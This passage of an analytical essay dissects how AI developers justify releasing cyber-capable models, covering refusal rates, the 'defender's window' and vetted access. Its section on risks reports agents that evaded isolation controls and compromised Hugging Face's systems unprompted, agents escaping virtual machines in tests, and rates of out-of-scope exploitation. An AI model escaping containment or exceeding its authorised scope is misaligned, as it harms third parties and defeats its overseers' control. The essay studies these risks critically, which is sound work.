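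The Astra texts mostly avoid mixing the two claims, but their comparisons of refusal rates with GPT-5.6 Sol show only that the safeguards improved, not that risk fell. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the test requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent, about 4.8 times as many. But Astra is also better at attacks. If each request that got through enabled more than 4.8 times as much damage, misuse would do more damage overall than before, assuming that attackers made the same requests equally often.

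The sentence about defenders as a "central pillar" is ambiguous for a different reason. It appears in a text about a general release, but OpenAI reserved the advanced defensive functions for testers and Daybreak members. According to Campus Technology, the public version can still do defensive tasks. Only fixes people make with that version can count as risk reduction from the general release.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the "defender's window", November

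OpenAI made a more clearly defensive argument when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber. The Indian Express article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* summarizes several of the company's statements, and Help Net Security describes the safeguards.

| OpenAI's statement, as reported | Label |
|---|---|
| The model should help researchers find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them | Risk reduction |
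| Attempts to misuse AI are increasing | Change of baseline |
| OpenAI's researchers found serious flaws in Firefox and Linux and sent maintainers proposed patches | Risk reduction |
| Additional monitoring, protection against stolen credentials and checks on high-risk requests limit misuse | Safeguard |
| The model completes far more exploit tasks than Astra, which refuses them | Offset as written |

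The Firefox and Linux results are the best evidence in this argument, but OpenAI's researchers produced them. OpenAI could have sent the same reports and patches without releasing GPT-6 Cyber. To support the release, the results have to show what customers could do with the model that OpenAI could not do for them. Testing a bank's private network is a plausible example.

The launch also drew on an argument that OpenAI had been making since the summer. In July, agents running OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, called the incident a "watershed moment" because it showed what typical attackers would be able to do within months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published on October 21, defines the window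 as a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". The argument has four steps:

1. The strongest models can find and fix flaws much faster than people can.
2. Most attackers do not have equally strong models yet.
3. They will soon, because openly available models are catching up.
4. Defenders should therefore use the strongest models now, so that they can repair their systems first.

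This is a risk-reduction argument. The benefit depends entirely on preventing break-ins, so an unrelated benefit such as a cancer drug could not replace it. It is also a good argument for giving defenders access quickly, because they need to install protection before attackers get a substitute for the AI model. In Commey's model, if defenders take an average of four months and attackers an average of six, defenders finish first 60 percent of the time, provided that the developer does not release the AI model publicly in the meantime.

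OpenAI has not measured the window. *Defense Factory*, OpenAI's account of how it automates its own defenses, charts the window as the gap between the defenses organizations have in place and the capabilities that are widely available. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrative, not as measurements or forecasts. In the chart, defensive capability stays flat until organizations adopt continuous defense, so access to a strong model does not open the window unless people change how they work.

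OpenAI says defenders have a second advantage because they can give an AI agent direct access to their own code. Unlike a head start with the model, this advantage would last after attackers obtained similar models. It is weakest for open-source software, since attackers can read that code too.

### Five recurring moves

The same few moves appear in many release arguments, though no company in these cases makes all of them.

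| Move | Where it appears | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One word for both claims | The Daybreak post and other OpenAI statements of the summer | The Astra safety overview |
| A baseline that changes midway | The Daybreak post | Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview |
| Flaws found counted as attacks prevented | In a milder form, some press coverage of GPT-6 Cyber | The developers' own statements, read closely |
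| Results of defender-only access credited to general release | The Astra post of September 1 comes closest | The Astra safety overview |
| Later defense set against present exposure | The Daybreak post | Anthropic's reasons; the delay before Astra's release |

#### One word for both claims

OpenAI writes in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that advanced models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. In the next sentence, it promises to deploy such models "responsibly and broadly for the benefit of all humanity". The word "benefit" can cover both the prevented break-ins and everything else people do with the models, so it obscures the shift from claiming that release reduces risk to claiming that its benefits offset the risk.

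A list can also mix the defense claim with the benefit claim. In June, while limiting access to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI complained that the limits kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Of these groups, only the cyber defenders exist to prevent attacks. A reader can separate the claims by crossing out the defenders, which in this case leaves most of the complaint intact.

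#### A baseline that changes midway

In the Daybreak post, OpenAI describes the value of defense relative to a future in which attackers widely use AI, and the risk of reduced safeguards relative to "standard model usage" today. Both comparisons are reasonable, but an analyst cannot subtract one from the other, because one baseline is a future threat and the other is a different version of the product.

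The "defender's window" can lead to a similar mistake in arguments for general release. Suppose a public release would help attackers do 12 units of extra damage a month until open models catch up. If catching up takes six months, the release adds 72 units of damage, and defender-only access would have given defenders a six-month head start. If it takes one month, the release adds only 12 units, but the head start is also only a month. A developer therefore cannot claim both that the gap is long enough to make the head start valuable and that it is short enough to make public release harmless. OpenAI did not make this mistake in the October blueprint, where it argued for giving the models to defenders.

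#### Flaws found counted as attacks prevented

None of the developers equates a number of flaws found with a number of attacks prevented. Anthropic said that most of its early findings had no patch. In the Daybreak post, OpenAI reports over 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel under a heading about finding and patching, but says that work to fix them is still under way.

Press summaries tend to omit such qualifications. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's preview of GPT-6 Cyber. But according to ETV Bharat, OpenAI had sent maintainers candidate patches for its critical Linux findings, and work on other fixes was continuing. Mistaking flaws found for flaws fixed makes it easier to make the larger mistake of counting them as attacks prevented.

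#### Results of defender-only access credited to general release

A developer might argue that because vetted defenders have fixed many flaws with a model, the public should have it too. OpenAI did not argue this for Astra, but readers could easily draw that conclusion from the "central pillar" sentence. The results of vetted access usually support more vetted access. They support a general release only if the repairs have removed enough flaws to make the public version less dangerous, or if defenders outside the program could achieve similar results without the restricted functions.

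#### Later defense set against present exposure

OpenAI expanded Daybreak on August 10 but would not require individual users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make stolen passwords much less useful, until September 1. It also planned to improve monitoring "in the coming weeks". Neither measure could reduce the risk during the first three weeks, unless some users adopted the keys early. Patches that arrive after a release have the same timing problem as these safeguards.

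OpenAI handled the timing better with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening the safeguards, and it restricted the advanced cyber functions from the start. It still expects to loosen some checks later because they interfere with legitimate work.

### The best replies

Developers have good replies to much of this criticism. One is that refusing to help defenders has its own risks. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with their protections removed, while the researchers' tools refuse the same requests.

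The earlier formula shows when this reply is correct. In the worked example, a general release with 50 percent coverage produced a harm of 980. Suppose a stricter filter lowers the help to attackers, u, from 1.4 to 1.3, but blocks so much defensive work that coverage falls to 35 percent. Harm then rises to 1,027. At that coverage, the filter would lower harm only if it reduced u below about 1.24. A developer who makes this reply is making a risk-reduction claim, and should estimate how much defensive work its filters block.

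Vetted access avoids part of this trade-off because a developer can keep strict filters for the public and relax them for people it has checked. The reply therefore supports programs like Daybreak more strongly than it supports weaker filters for everyone.

Another good reply is that attackers will soon have similar models whatever one company does. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* recounts a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that models capable of serious cyberattacks were months away from being broadly available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks open-weight models with cyber capabilities are only a few months behind the strongest models.

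A well-funded group with such a model could afford to search for exploits. According to TechCrunch's figures, OpenAI's search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 working exploits. But The Cipher Brief notes that outside experts did not consider the models a wholly new threat, and that most outcomes still depend on basic security.

If the forecast is right, defenders need access soon, and withholding a model will protect people only for a limited time. That does not mean the developer should release it to everyone now, because a head start of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to install patches. The case for public release is stronger when the model only matches what attackers already have, because defenders then have no head start to lose.

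### Broad or narrow access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about how many defenders should have the strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had admitted only about 200 organizations by the end of June. OpenAI argued for broader access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan published in April 2026. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI favors giving trusted defenders access under tighter controls instead of limiting it to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI wanted to include government agencies at every level and smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

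The case for narrow access is strongest for shared software. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, millions of users can receive the repair without using the AI model. A small program that includes the makers of the most important software can therefore protect many people.

Wider access helps with problems that a software maker cannot fix, such as a hospital server with the wrong settings or an old account that still has access to patient records. Someone has to look for these in each organization, and small organizations often have the least help. The Cipher Brief reports that a US executive order signed in June also pushes to give defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

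But each additional account is another way for an attacker to reach the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 0.1 percent chance per year of theft or misuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen or misused in a year is about 5 percent with 50 accounts and about 95 percent with 3,000. A stolen account may do little damage if the developer notices quickly. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to restrict or revoke access when it detects misuse. A program depends more on that ability as it admits more people.

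Both companies use several levels of access or add users in stages. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers at first, although it had argued for broad access in April. A compromise would match the model to the task. Many small organizations could use a model that reviews settings and prepares patches, and only professional testers would get one that writes working exploits.

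### Risks from models with fewer safeguards

OpenAI's statements show that the earlier worked example was too optimistic in assuming that defender-only access gives attackers no help. In its Daybreak post, the company warns about misuse and about misalignment, in which a model takes actions its users did not authorize.

The Hugging Face incident involved the second risk. OpenAI says it had reduced the safeguards on its models to test their cyber abilities fully. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both companies' systems. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Still, the incident shows that a model can cause harm without a malicious user, so checking users' identities is not enough.

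Later tests suggest that training can reduce this risk considerably. ETV Bharat reports how often two models without safety instructions avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope.

| Model | Stayed within scope | Expected failures in 10,000 such tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 94.49% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 99.93% | 7 |

With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in every test. The tests deliberately tempted the models, so the figures do not predict how often failures happen in ordinary use. They do give some idea of the risks OpenAI was referring to when it released GPT-5.6 Cyber in August "despite these risks". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI extended GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers on the same day it launched its successor.

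OpenAI advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and to supervise high-risk work, but isolation can fail. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten its network restrictions, but a customer with weaker defenses might not have made the same repairs. An analyst estimating the harm from defender-only access should therefore include some harm from such escapes and subtract the effect of the repairs separately.

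### When critics dismiss real hardening

Critics of AI companies can make the opposite mistake and treat every mention of defense as an excuse. In the strongest counterexample so far, CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI models to help identify six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented the attacks it had observed.

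This evidence covers more of the steps between finding a flaw and preventing an attack than most developers' evidence does. A critic can reasonably object that OpenAI is describing its own success, and that its account leaves unclear whether the attackers were criminals or researchers running tests. Even so, it would be unreasonable to claim that finding flaws never leads to protection. OpenAI also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used its models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that fixes for all four are public.

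Some critics point out that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models they recommend for defense, so they gain from convincing people that everyone needs AI to stay safe. That is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but a patch still fixes a vulnerability when the company profits from it.

A critic who shows that a sentence makes only an offset claim has not shown that the release is harmful. The "Despite these risks" sentence contains no evidence that Daybreak lowers harm, but Daybreak may lower harm anyway. If it does, the evidence from Poland would support a claim that OpenAI had failed to state properly.

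In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray accepts that a model which finds flaws for attackers can help defenders fix them, and that a model which writes exploits can help defenders check whether a patch works. But he compares using AI without basic security to deploying "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door". He says organizations should first know what systems they have, which ones are exposed and how quickly they can install updates.

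Murray's criticism leads to questions that a developer can answer with evidence. In the MikroTik case, a critic can accept that the fixes work but still ask how many owners have installed them, and whether the people who run small offices and clinics know their routers need an update.
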